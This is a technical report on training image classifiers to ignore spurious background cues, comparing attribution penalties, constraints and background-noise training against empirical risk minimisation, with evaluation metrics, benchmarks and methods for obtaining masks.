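# Training classifiers not to rely on image backgrounds: attribution penalties, constraints and their cost against empirical risk minimisation

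## Why classifiers rely on backgrounds and what a mask adds to training

An image classifier is a function, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cow" or "malignant". Its developers start from a training set of labelled pictures and adjust the network's parameters until its predictions match the labels. The standard recipe is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the parameters that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible. With images $x_i$, labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as a prediction gets worse, the objective is

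$$\min_\theta \ L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Most developers also add weight decay, a small charge on large parameters. Nothing else enters.

No term in this formula depends on where in the picture the evidence lies. Photographs of cows usually contain grass, and if grass accompanies the label "cow" throughout the training set, a network can lower its loss by detecting grass. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, which holds in the training data but may not hold in use. The core region consists of the pixels that belong to the object or sign that defines the label. The background region is the rest of the picture, or any part of it that someone has marked as irrelevant to the label. Since 2017 researchers have proposed various training objectives that take a map of the background region as an extra input and use it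 to reduce the network's reliance on that region.

### Cows on beaches and patches on skin

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, none of its top five labels named an animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier trained at ten locations misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from locations it had never seen. Cropping every image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so background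 is only part of the explanation. Lighting also changes from site to site, and a rectangular crop still includes some background.

A medical case isolates the effect of the background much better. Many photographs in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion images, show a coloured calibration patch next to the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on this data, then pasted patches into 361 test photographs of malignant lesions without covering the lesions. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions the classifier caught, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. To check that the patches had not simply hidden useful skin, they filled the same areas with synthetic skin instead and found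 no comparable drop.

In the reverse experiment, Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of benign images, and the classifier still labelled 78.8% of them benign, down from 99.9%. So it had learned something about lesions, but the patch outweighed that knowledge when the two conflicted. The ordinary test set did not reveal this problem because its malignant images also lacked patches, and sensitivity there was 0.902.

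Backgrounds carry this sort of signal in general photo collections as well. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained networks on pictures from ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, after blotting out the object. On nine broad classes these networks were about 40–50% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained in the normal way also learn this signal. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested six such networks on scenes with the object painted out. They still named the missing object's exact class, out of a thousand, 13.3% of the time on average.

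### Why ERM does not favour the object

A model with two pixels shows how ERM can produce a classifier that relies on the background. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $x_1$ be an object pixel and $x_2$ a background pixel, and let the model be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with squared error as the loss. Suppose both pixels equal $y$ in every training image. The loss is then $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$, which is zero for any two weights that sum to 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the object and $(0, 1)$ only the background, but both give zero loss, so ERM does not favour either. If the background is then reversed, so that $x_2 = -y$, the model that uses only the object is still right on every image, while the one that uses only the background is always wrong.

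Weight decay favours the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, regardless of which pixel belongs to the object. If the background signal is twice as strong as the object signal, so that $x_2 = 2y$, zero loss requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. The background then supplies 0.8 of the output and the object 0.2. Reversing the background changes the output to $-0.6y$, so every prediction is wrong even though the object pixel still predicts the label perfectly.

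When the background predicts the label better than the object does, minimising training loss favours the background. If the object feature $x_1$ matches the label in only 90% of the training images while the background feature $x_2 = y$ in all of them, the only weights with zero loss are $(0, 1)$, so ERM selects the pure background model.

Theoretical work finds the same behaviour in richer settings. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) treats tasks in which the object completely determines the label, so the best predictor on the training data does not need the background. Gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss still produces models that rely on it. The paper attributes this to a preference for large margins, which in a linear model amounts to the preference for small weights in the example above. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut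 Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small nonlinear network, a simple spurious feature competes with a more complicated true one during training and eventually suppresses it. The spurious feature is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is at its maximum. These models are stylised, but they suggest that a clean, predictive object is unlikely to protect a classifier by itself.

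### What the mask adds

Throughout this report, a mask $m$ is a map of the same height and width as the image, with the value 1 on the background region and 0 on the core region. Some papers instead use a core mask $c$, which marks the core region, and $m = 1 - c$ converts one into the other. Masks may also be soft, with values between 0 and 1. A mask does not have to cover everything outside the object. For the skin photographs, it could mark only the calibration patch.

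The label "benign" on a photograph with a patch is equally consistent with "this lesion looks harmless" and "this picture contains a patch". More photographs from the same source would not show which meaning is correct, because the patch would appear in the same places. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as labels that under-specify the task, and proposes training on triplets of image, label and mask. The mask indicates which of the many models with equally low training loss the developer wants, which no number of labels can do. In the two-pixel example, the mask $(0, 1)$ singles out the weights $(1, 0)$.

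Heo and colleagues call this approach "machine learning from explanations", and much of the field is known as "learning from explanations". The name slightly overstates what is provided, which is usually just a mask marking the irrelevant pixels, without any reasons.

A mask also requires the nuisance to be confined to part of the image, and some nuisances are spread throughout it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, which a mask could cover. But in a sample of 100 images from one hospital system, an average of about 36 of 49 image subregions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. (Each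 subregion's features draw on a wide area of the image, so the cue is probably less local than that figure suggests.) Pneumonia was far more common in one system's X-rays than in another's (34.2% against 1.2%), so a pneumonia detector could improve its predictions by using such cues, and a background mask would not remove those that lie over the lungs.

### Attribution and the input gradient

To discourage reliance on the masked pixels, a training objective needs some measure of that reliance. One option is an attribution, which scores how much each pixel or image location contributed to the model's output. The simplest of the many ways to compute one is the input gradient, the derivative of a model output, or of the loss, with respect to each pixel. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the output or loss a lot.

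In the two-pixel model the input gradient of the output is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right) = (w_1,\ w_2),$$

which is simply the weights. For the model with weights 0.2 and 0.4 it correctly shows the background pixel as the more influential one, and it is the same for every image. A neural network has no such single pair of numbers. Its gradient differs from image to image and describes only small changes around each, so a gradient near zero on a patch does not guarantee that removing the patch would leave the prediction alone.

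### Three ways to use a mask

The oldest family penalises background attributions. Write $a_\theta(x)$ for the attribution map and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \ L(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i) \big\|^2,$$

where the second term is the attribution penalty and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, its weight relative to the ordinary loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the version with input gradients. In the two-pixel model with equally strong and perfectly predictive pixels, the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$, and any positive $\lambda$ makes $(1, 0)$ the unique best answer.

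A second family turns the penalty into an attribution constraint. The developer minimises the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$ subject to a stated limit $\varepsilon$ on background attribution:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i) \big\|^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The limit, unlike $\lambda$, is a requirement that someone can write down before training and check afterwards. Ross and colleagues decided against hard constraints because masks drawn by people can be imprecise. That objection is strongest when the limit is zero. With a looser limit, such as $|w_2| \le 0.1$ in the two-pixel model, training may settle on $(0.9, 0.1)$, which still classifies every image correctly when the background reverses.

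The remaining family does without attributions. It changes the background during training and asks for the right label anyway:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + m_i \odot z),\, y_i\big)\Big],$$

with $z$ a random perturbation such as Gaussian noise. This is the core risk minimisation of Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*; Heo and colleagues also use the worst perturbation within a given size in place of a random one. Someone has to choose the perturbation, and Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because that choice depends on the domain.

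The first and last families are equivalent in the two-pixel model. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $x_2$ raises the expected squared error by exactly $\sigma^2 w_2^2$, which is the gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. In a deep network they differ, because noise of a realistic size moves the input well outside the small neighbourhood where the gradient accurately predicts changes in the output.

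### When the background is legitimate evidence

A classifier should sometimes use the background. Singla and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "matchstick" class, where the flame's glare can make the match unrecognisable but the flame is still good evidence that a match is there. In one of their images, most of the match lies outside the frame and the classifier gets the answer right from the flame. Their objective therefore lets a developer mark the whole image as core ($m = 0$ everywhere) when the object is not visible, which turns the objective back into ERM for that image.

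Singla and colleagues compared, for each class, the images that one network wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 101 classes, either the core or the spurious features were associated with the errors, and the other kind with the correct predictions. The spurious features were associated with the errors in 84 of these classes and corrected for misleading core features in the other 17. These are counts of classes in a single network, so they do not give the share of images that spurious features help or harm. They also found a feature, probably mountains, that is background for "marmot" and "ski" but core for "valley" and "volcano", so whether a mask is correct depends on the label.

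Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that ImageNet classifiers rely more on the background when the object is small or far from the centre. In the nine-class experiments of Xiao and colleagues, about 35% of images were classified correctly with their original background but wrongly with a random one, though cutting and pasting the objects may have caused some of these errors.

In the earlier two-pixel model, the object pixel matches the label in 90% of images and the background pixel matches it in all of them. With the penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ added, the minimum has $w_2 > w_1$ for $\lambda$ below 0.45 and $w_1 > w_2$ above it. When $\lambda$ is below 0.45, the model follows the background whenever the two pixels disagree, so it scores 100% on images like the training set and 0% if the background reverses. When $\lambda$ is above 0.45, the model follows the object and scores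 90% in both cases. Which classifier is better depends on how likely the background is to change in use, and the training set contains no information about that.

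## Measuring reliance on the background and choosing a model

An ordinary test set has the same limitation, because its images usually come from the same source as the training images. Two networks can have nearly equal clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) but respond very differently to changes in the background. Singla and colleagues compared 42 pretrained networks, including EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, which had clean accuracies of 87.18% and 87.55%. With noise added to the background, EfficientNet-B4 scored 91.16% and Inception-V4 scored 81.93%. To find out whether a training method has worked, a developer needs a test that changes only the background.

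### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and RCS

Core accuracy is the accuracy on images with noise on the background region only. Spurious accuracy is the accuracy on images with noise on the core region only. Let $D_k$ be the test images of class $k$, $K$ the number of classes and $\hat y(x)$ the network's predicted label. Core accuracy $C$ and spurious accuracy $S$ are then

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x\in D_k}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x+\sigma\, m\odot z)=k\big],$$

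$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x\in D_k}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x+\sigma\,(1-m)\odot z)=k\big],$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise of variance 1, $\sigma$ sets its strength (0.25 in the experiments of Singla and colleagues), and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A high core accuracy is good, since the network copes without a clear background. A low spurious accuracy suggests that the network needs the object, but a network that any noise confuses will also score low.

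The gap $C - S$ is therefore hard to interpret by itself. DeiT-B/16 had a core accuracy of 94.62% and a spurious accuracy of 91.61%, a gap of 3 points. CLIP ViT-B/32, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 65.41% and 55.83%, a gap of almost 10 points. But DeiT-B/16 made so few errors under either kind of noise that its gap could not have been large.

Relative core sensitivity (RCS) corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average $\bar a = (C+S)/2$. If $\bar a$ is at most 0.5, the gap is largest when $S = 0$ and $C = 2\bar a$, so the maximum is $2\bar a$. If $\bar a$ is at least 0.5, the gap is largest when $C = 1$ and $S = 2\bar a - 1$, which makes the maximum $2(1-\bar a)$. Together these give

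$$\text{RCS} = \frac{C-S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The result is 0.22 for DeiT-B/16 and 0.12 for CLIP ViT-B/32, the reverse of the order by raw gap.

When $\bar a$ is below 0.5, the denominator is just $C+S$, and the formula reduces to $(C-S)/(C+S)$. This case applies to the ResNet-50 networks (a standard architecture) that Singla and colleagues trained on Salient ImageNet-1M, a version of ImageNet with masks that they derived from a network's activation maps. Their ERM network had a mean core accuracy of 52.02% and a mean spurious accuracy of 12.12%. A network trained with both background noise and an input-gradient penalty had 63.86% and 8.97%. Hence

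$$\text{RCS}_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{0.5202-0.1212}{0.5202+0.1212} \approx 0.62, \qquad \text{RCS}_{\text{combined}} = \frac{0.6386-0.0897}{0.6386+0.0897} \approx 0.75.$$

The published values, 0.624 and 0.759, are averages over four trials, and the average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of averages. Suppose two trials both have a core accuracy of 0.64, with spurious accuracies of 0.06 and 0.12. Their RCS values are 0.829 and 0.684, which average 0.756, while computing RCS from the mean accuracies of 0.64 and 0.09 gives 0.753.

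RCS measures only how much more a network depends on the object than on the background, so anyone comparing training methods should also look at clean, core and spurious accuracy. ViT-T/16, a small network, has an RCS of 0.52, although background noise cut its accuracy from 61.06% to 36.81%. Wide ResNet-50 has a lower RCS, 0.47, but background noise did not lower its accuracy (93.09% before, 93.36% after).

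### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy needs no noise. The evaluator divides the test set into groups, such as each combination of label and background type, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x)=y\big],$$

with $D_g$ the test images in group $g$. If a network relies on the background, it should do worst in the groups where the background points to the wrong label.

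This works only if the test set contains such groups. Heo and colleagues divide the skin-lesion photographs into three: benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant. Their ERM network scored 96.5%, 55.9% and 79.6% on these, so the patch clearly affected its predictions. But the archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so the most dangerous error, calling a melanoma benign because a patch lies beside it, cannot lower the worst-group accuracy on this data. Detecting that error requires an intervention such as pasting in patches, as Nauta and colleagues did.

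The groups also differ between datasets. For digits and plant leaves, Heo and colleagues use the labels as groups, so "worst group" means the worst digit or the worse of two leaf classes. They find the worst group in each run before averaging over runs. A method that uses group labels instead of masks averaged 72.4%, 63.2% and 64.1% accuracy on the three skin-lesion groups, but its worst-group accuracy was 58.5% because different groups came last in different runs.

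### Weaknesses of the noise test

The noise test relies on the fact that noise in a region cannot affect a network that does not use the region. But noise may also affect a network that made little use of the original background. Photographs do not normally have Gaussian noise on everything except the object, and a network may fail on such a picture because the noise resembles a texture it learned in training.

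Noise can also miss real reliance on the background, because it leaves the original background visible underneath. In the two-pixel model with weights 0.2 and 0.4, reversing the background makes every prediction wrong. But noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on $x_2$ moves the output by only about 0.1, far too little to change its sign. Core and spurious accuracy are therefore both 100%, and RCS is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

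A network trained on background noise, such as the combined method's in the RCS example, has a further advantage because the test resembles its training. Singla and colleagues had to leave the noise out of randomly chosen batches to stop networks from overfitting to it and losing clean accuracy. In the RCS example, spurious accuracy fell slightly, whereas a general gain in noise tolerance would have raised it along with core accuracy. But the network could have learned to tolerate noise only where it met noise in training, which would also raise core accuracy.

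The choice of masks can change the conclusion too. Singla and Feizi (2021) ran the first version of the test in *Salient ImageNet*. They added noise to specific spurious features and to core features, and found no significant difference between the resulting losses for four standard networks, including a ResNet-50. However, the spurious masks often overlapped the object, and the two losses came from different sets of images. Singla and colleagues then used one set of images and treated everything outside the core as background. With these changes, a standard ResNet-50 lost 7.75 points under background noise and 34.64 under object noise.

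They also widened the core masks, which often missed parts of the object, by up to 30 pixels in every direction. On an image 224 pixels across, this leaves a broad rim of background around the object largely free of noise. Core accuracy is therefore a poor test of reliance on the background right around the object.

### Replacing the background, and looking at heatmaps

A more direct test replaces the whole background with a flat colour, noise, or the background of another photograph. A background from another photograph looks natural, but the edges where the object was pasted in do not. Xiao and colleagues control for these edges by comparing backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from random classes. Both versions have the edges, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from what the background reveals about the label.

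How much a network appears to rely on the background depends on what replaces it. Heo and colleagues tested an ERM network on plant leaves after filling the background with the average pixel value of the training set, and its worst-group accuracy was 54.8%. With noise of three increasing strengths in the background, it was 43.5%, 38.1% and 22.0%. No single replacement gives the true figure, but a network that ignored the background would score the same with all of them. A spread this large is therefore evidence of reliance, and a good score with one replacement is only weak evidence that a network ignores the background.

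Replacing the background can reveal reliance on it that an easier test misses. Heo and colleagues trained one network to withstand the worst small perturbations of the patches in their images. It correctly classified 99.0% of benign lesions with patches, but 62.2% (standard deviation 17 points over three runs) after they painted the patches over in a skin-like colour.

Many papers also present heatmaps, which display an attribution over the image, as evidence that a network no longer relies on the background. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested how well heatmaps reveal a known fault. They placed every bird in a training set on one sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without any animal, so its predictions showed that it had learned to use the background.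 Heatmaps from the attribution methods they tested also highlighted the background.

People made poor use of this. In one study, 54 participants judged whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. With plain gradient heatmaps, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the median was 3 for both.

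A heatmap concentrated on the object is even weaker evidence. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution methods produce nearly the same map after the learned weights in the network's upper layers are replaced with random ones, so those maps are not proof of what the network does. If the training loss penalised the same attribution that the heatmap displays, a clean heatmap confirms only that the penalty was low.

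### The benchmarks

Decoy MNIST is the simplest of a handful of datasets that recur in this literature. It adds a decoy to small images of handwritten digits. In Ross and colleagues' original version, the decoy is a grey square in a corner whose shade encodes the digit during training and is random at test time. They reported 55% test accuracy for ERM. Heo and colleagues changed the design because existing methods had all done about equally well on an earlier version. Their decoy fills half the image, on a randomly chosen side, and indicates a different digit at test time. Their ERM network scored 15.1%, little better than guessing. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, report 63.9% for ERM on a dataset also called Decoy MNIST. They also built Decoy DERM, which applies the idea to small medical images of skin.

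The ISIC benchmark uses the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches. Heo and colleagues use 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, with masks that cover only the patches. They split the images at random, so the test set has the same spurious correlation as the training set.

In the plant benchmark, the task is to tell healthy leaves from those with *Cercospora* leaf spot, which causes black spots. Standard networks used the nutrient medium around the leaf to classify the images. The mask covers everything except the leaf. Because no photographs from outside the laboratory are available, Heo and colleagues test on the same kind of images with the background replaced.

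They also took six classes from Salient ImageNet (rhinoceros beetle, dowitcher, Alaskan tundra wolf, dragonfly, gorilla and snoek), with about 600 images in total. A quarter of these form the test set, so each test image accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, to study worst-group accuracy. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so unlike ISIC it contains every combination of label and background.

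| Benchmark | Masked region | ERM in Heo and colleagues | ERM in Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Decoy | 15.1% average, 10.5% worst group | 63.9% average, 22.4% worst group |
| ISIC | Coloured patch | 77.3% average, 55.9% worst group | 82.0% average, 51.7% worst group |
| Plant leaves | Everything except the leaf | 71.3% average, 54.8% worst group | 70.8% average, 52.5% worst group |
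| Salient ImageNet subset | Irrelevant region for each class | 96.4% accuracy, RCS 0.479 | 99.1% accuracy, RCS 0.485 |

These rows show why scores from different papers cannot be compared directly. ERM uses no mask and has no penalty to tune, yet its accuracy on Decoy MNIST differs by almost 49 points between papers. A method that scored 60% would be a great success in one paper and a failure in the other. The safe comparison is with the ERM network in the same paper, though even that baseline can be noisy. In the experiments of Ghitu and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of ERM on plant leaves had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

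"Average accuracy" also means different things for different datasets. For Decoy MNIST and plant leaves, it is measured on images with altered backgrounds, so it cannot show how much accuracy a method loses on ordinary images. For ISIC, it is the unweighted mean of the three groups' accuracies, which gives malignant lesions far more weight than their share of the data.

Architecture and pretraining also matter. CDEP, which penalises a different kind of attribution, beat the input-gradient penalty on ISIC in its original paper but had no clear advantage when Heo and colleagues repeated the comparison. They point out that the original paper used a network pretrained on ImageNet and reported F1, which combines precision and recall, while they trained a small network from scratch and reported worst-group accuracy.

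Results can fail to carry over even within one paper. The ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained by ERM had an RCS of 0.62 and a core accuracy of 52%, while a pretrained ResNet-50 had 0.46 and 84% on the same test images. Their training and test sets together contain 1,281,167 images, the same number as ImageNet's training set, so the pretrained network had very probably been trained on the test images.

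### Choosing a model with and without shifted data

Every method in this report has settings to choose, such as the penalty strength $\lambda$ or the size of a perturbation. Developers usually train several networks with different settings and keep the one that scores best on validation images, which are held back from training. Heo and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the gradient penalty, along with four strengths of weight decay.

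In their version of Decoy MNIST, the decoys mismatch the digits in the validation images as they do in the test images. Waterbirds also has a validation set balanced like its test set. Choosing a model on such validation data directly favours networks that ignore the background. Ordinary users do not have such data, because if they had plenty of images with the correlation broken, they could train on them.

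The advantage can be large. When Heo and colleagues trained on worst-case perturbations of the decoy, test accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 74.6% depending on the perturbation size. They reported 67.6% as their main result, so they evidently did not choose the size by its test score. Someone with only unshifted validation images would have had little reason to avoid the sizes that gave low test accuracy, because the decoy always indicates the correct class in those images.

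The two-pixel model with the 90% reliable object pixel shows how ordinary validation can select the wrong model. Accuracy on unshifted validation images is highest for any penalty strength below 0.45, because the resulting model follows the background and scores 100%, while the model that follows the object scores only 90%. Choosing the strongest penalty that lowers clean accuracy by at most 5 points also selects the model that follows the background.

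A developer who has masks for the validation images can use them to create the shift artificially. In the two-pixel model, giving each validation image a random background pixel reduces the accuracy of the classifier that follows the background to 50%, while the one that follows the object stays at 90%. With photographs, the developer can swap backgrounds between classes, fill them with a flat colour, or test on backgrounds alone, where accuracy should fall towards chance. It is best to select the model using a different edit from the one used in training, and to keep a third for the final report. Otherwise the chosen network may only be good at handling one kind of edit.

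Where the data naturally contains exceptions, such as benign lesions without patches, worst-group accuracy can be measured on the validation set without editing images. It is unreliable when a group has few images, and it cannot measure performance on combinations that never occur in the data.

After measuring reliance with these tests, the developer still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up to reduce it. In the two-pixel model, suppose that a share $q$ of the images in use have a random background and the rest resemble the training set. The model that follows the background then has an accuracy of $1 - q/2$, and the model that follows the object has an accuracy of 0.9, so the object model is better when $q$ exceeds 0.2. The developer has to estimate $q$ from knowledge of where the classifier will be used.

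## Obtaining the masks

Most labelled image datasets do not include masks, so a developer usually has to make or borrow them. The developer then has to decide what to mark, how precisely, and on how many images.

### What to mark

A mask can cover everything outside the object, as in the plant benchmark, or only an artefact that someone has noticed, like the coloured patches in the skin photographs. Marking one artefact takes less work and leaves useful context alone, but it doesn't protect against other shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that suppressing some of a dataset's shortcuts can make a network rely more on the rest. Marking everything outside the object also covers shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but it can penalise legitimate evidence such as the flame on a matchstick.

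The choice of mask can also affect how much data a network needs. Ross and colleagues made toy images of 5 × 5 pixels with two classes separated by two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours. Images in the other class satisfied neither rule. The network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy without masks, but fewer than 100 with a mask on everything except the corners. A mask on the corners alone lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, because it penalised the rule the network normally learned without indicating the other one. The reduction in data would presumably be smaller on real photographs, where a mask cannot narrow the search to four pixels.

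### Masks drawn by people

The most direct method is to have people draw the masks, which is expensive when the task needs a specialist such as a radiologist. Researchers who insert an artefact themselves, as in Decoy MNIST, get exact masks without annotation because their code sets the artefact's position. Results on such benchmarks are therefore obtained with better masks than most developers will have.

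### Activation maps checked by crowd workers

Singla and Feizi found a way to turn a few human judgements into masks for many images. Singla and colleagues extended it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes to build Salient ImageNet-1M. They used the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small worst-case perturbations, since the neurons of such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is

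$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the neuron to the class's output. Keeping the five most important neurons for each class gave 5,000 pairs of a class and a neuron (the papers call the neurons "features").

Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly, along with a description of the class and three example photographs. They then decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority chose the main object for 4,370 pairs, which became core, and the other 630 became spurious. At least one neuron was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious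 in 15.

At $0.10 each, the 19,200 judgements for the 768 classes added in the second paper cost about $1,920. At the same rate, a million hand-drawn masks would cost $100,000, and drawing a mask takes longer than answering a question.

Each neuron's activation map then serves as a mask. The map is a coarse grid of the neuron's responses across the image, rescaled from 0 to 1 and enlarged to image size. To check whether a neuron highlighted the same pattern in other images, Singla and colleagues took the 260 images of the class that activated it most, about a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 of them. The majority saw the same pattern throughout for 96.48% of core pairs and 86.83% of spurious pairs, or 95.26% overall.

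These rates measure consistency, and a consistent map can still have the wrong outline. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image shows that the neuron responds to the wires. Workers could judge this neuron correctly even though its mask also covers the animal. Singla and colleagues treated everything outside the core as background in training, as they did in their noise test, partly because they had many more core maps than spurious ones. The core mask $c$ is the maximum of the core maps at each pixel.

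The training masks are also less reliable than the validation rates suggest. The validated core maps cover 565,950 distinct images, about 44% of the dataset. For training, Singla and colleagues applied all of a class's core maps to every image, even where the neurons responded weakly. Because the maps are rescaled, even an image without the pattern gets a bright region. They accepted these noisier masks to train on 1,054,221 images.

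### Segmentation models and language-image models

Segmentation models outline objects automatically. The best-known family is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). With the first version, a user could click on an object or draw a box around it to get its outline. SAM 3, released in late 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "cow" and outlines everything that matches. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this greatly reduces the cost of good masks. It also calls segmentation masks trustworthy because people have typically verified them, but nobody has verified the raw output of SAM 3, so a developer should still check a sample by hand. The developer also has to choose a phrase that fits the label. For the label "malignant", a phrase like "skin lesion" would produce the outline of the lesion but would not show which parts of it indicate cancer.

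Language-image models such as CLIP offer a rougher substitute. Attributing CLIP's score for how well a caption matches an image gives a map of the regions that contributed to the match. Hundal and colleagues object that these regions are coarse because CLIP was not trained for precise localisation. They trained six architectures on three datasets, guiding the networks' attention with either segmentation masks or CLIP regions. They then measured the overlap between attention and the true mask as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap was between 33.8% and 80.7% with segmentation masks and between 1.8% and 12.5% with CLIP regions. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the CLIP regions, because the networks guided by segmentation masks were trained to match the same kind of mask that the test used.

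A more basic problem is that CLIP itself relies on backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/32 had the lowest RCS of the 42 networks that Singla and colleagues tested. When they added noise to one background feature in 65 photographs of three-toed sloths, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67.7% to zero, although the noise may also have covered parts of the animals. Object regions derived from CLIP could therefore include background.

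### Masks inferred from a teacher network

Another approach needs a small set of images without the artefact. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, trained a "teacher" network on such a set and used it to make masks for the remaining images. If $E_{ij}$ is the size of the teacher's input gradient at a pixel, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mask is

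$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } E_{ij} < \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This marks whatever the teacher considers unimportant. A teacher that never learned to use the artefact should have a small gradient there.

They tested the idea on chest X-rays, with the tag "ABC" on normal images and "XYZ" on those showing pneumonia. The clean set was 10% or 1% (about 50 X-rays) of the training images. The student networks, trained with a penalty on activations in the marked regions, performed well, and swapping the tags had little effect on them. The students outperformed both teachers, which had F-scores of 0.869 and 0.668. With random masks, two of the three student architectures relied on the tags.

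The results were much weaker on knee X-rays with five grades of osteoarthritis. Only one of three architectures still performed well, and it remained somewhat sensitive to the tags. A higher $\tau$ marks more of the image, and so more of the tag, but it made two of the architectures rely more on the tags. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using validation images with altered tags, so a developer without such images might do worse.

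### Soft masks and the area around the object

Activation maps give soft masks, with values between 0 and 1. A pixel with $m = 0.5$ receives noise with half the usual standard deviation, and its squared gradient is weighted by $m^2 = 0.25$ in the penalty. If the core map has a value of only 0.3 on a cow's legs, then $m = 0.7$ there, and the penalty applies to part of the object at 49% of full strength.

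Widening the core region reduces this problem. The operation is called dilation, and it replaces each value of the core mask with the largest value nearby:

$$[\mathrm{dil}(c)]_{p,q} = \max_{-k\le u,v\le k} c_{p+u,\,q+v}.$$

Singla and colleagues apply the operation 15 times with $k = 2$ to get the 30-pixel widening in their noise test. This turns a single bright pixel into a square that covers about 7% of a 224 × 224 image. They note that training with widened masks would favour spurious features close to the object, since a network could use these without penalty. They do not widen their own training masks, so some of the noise falls on parts of the object that the maps missed.

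Zhang and colleagues instead widen the background mask by one pixel in each direction, because units in the network's internal maps also respond to pixels around their position. This does little harm for an isolated tag, but around an object it would mark part of the object as background.

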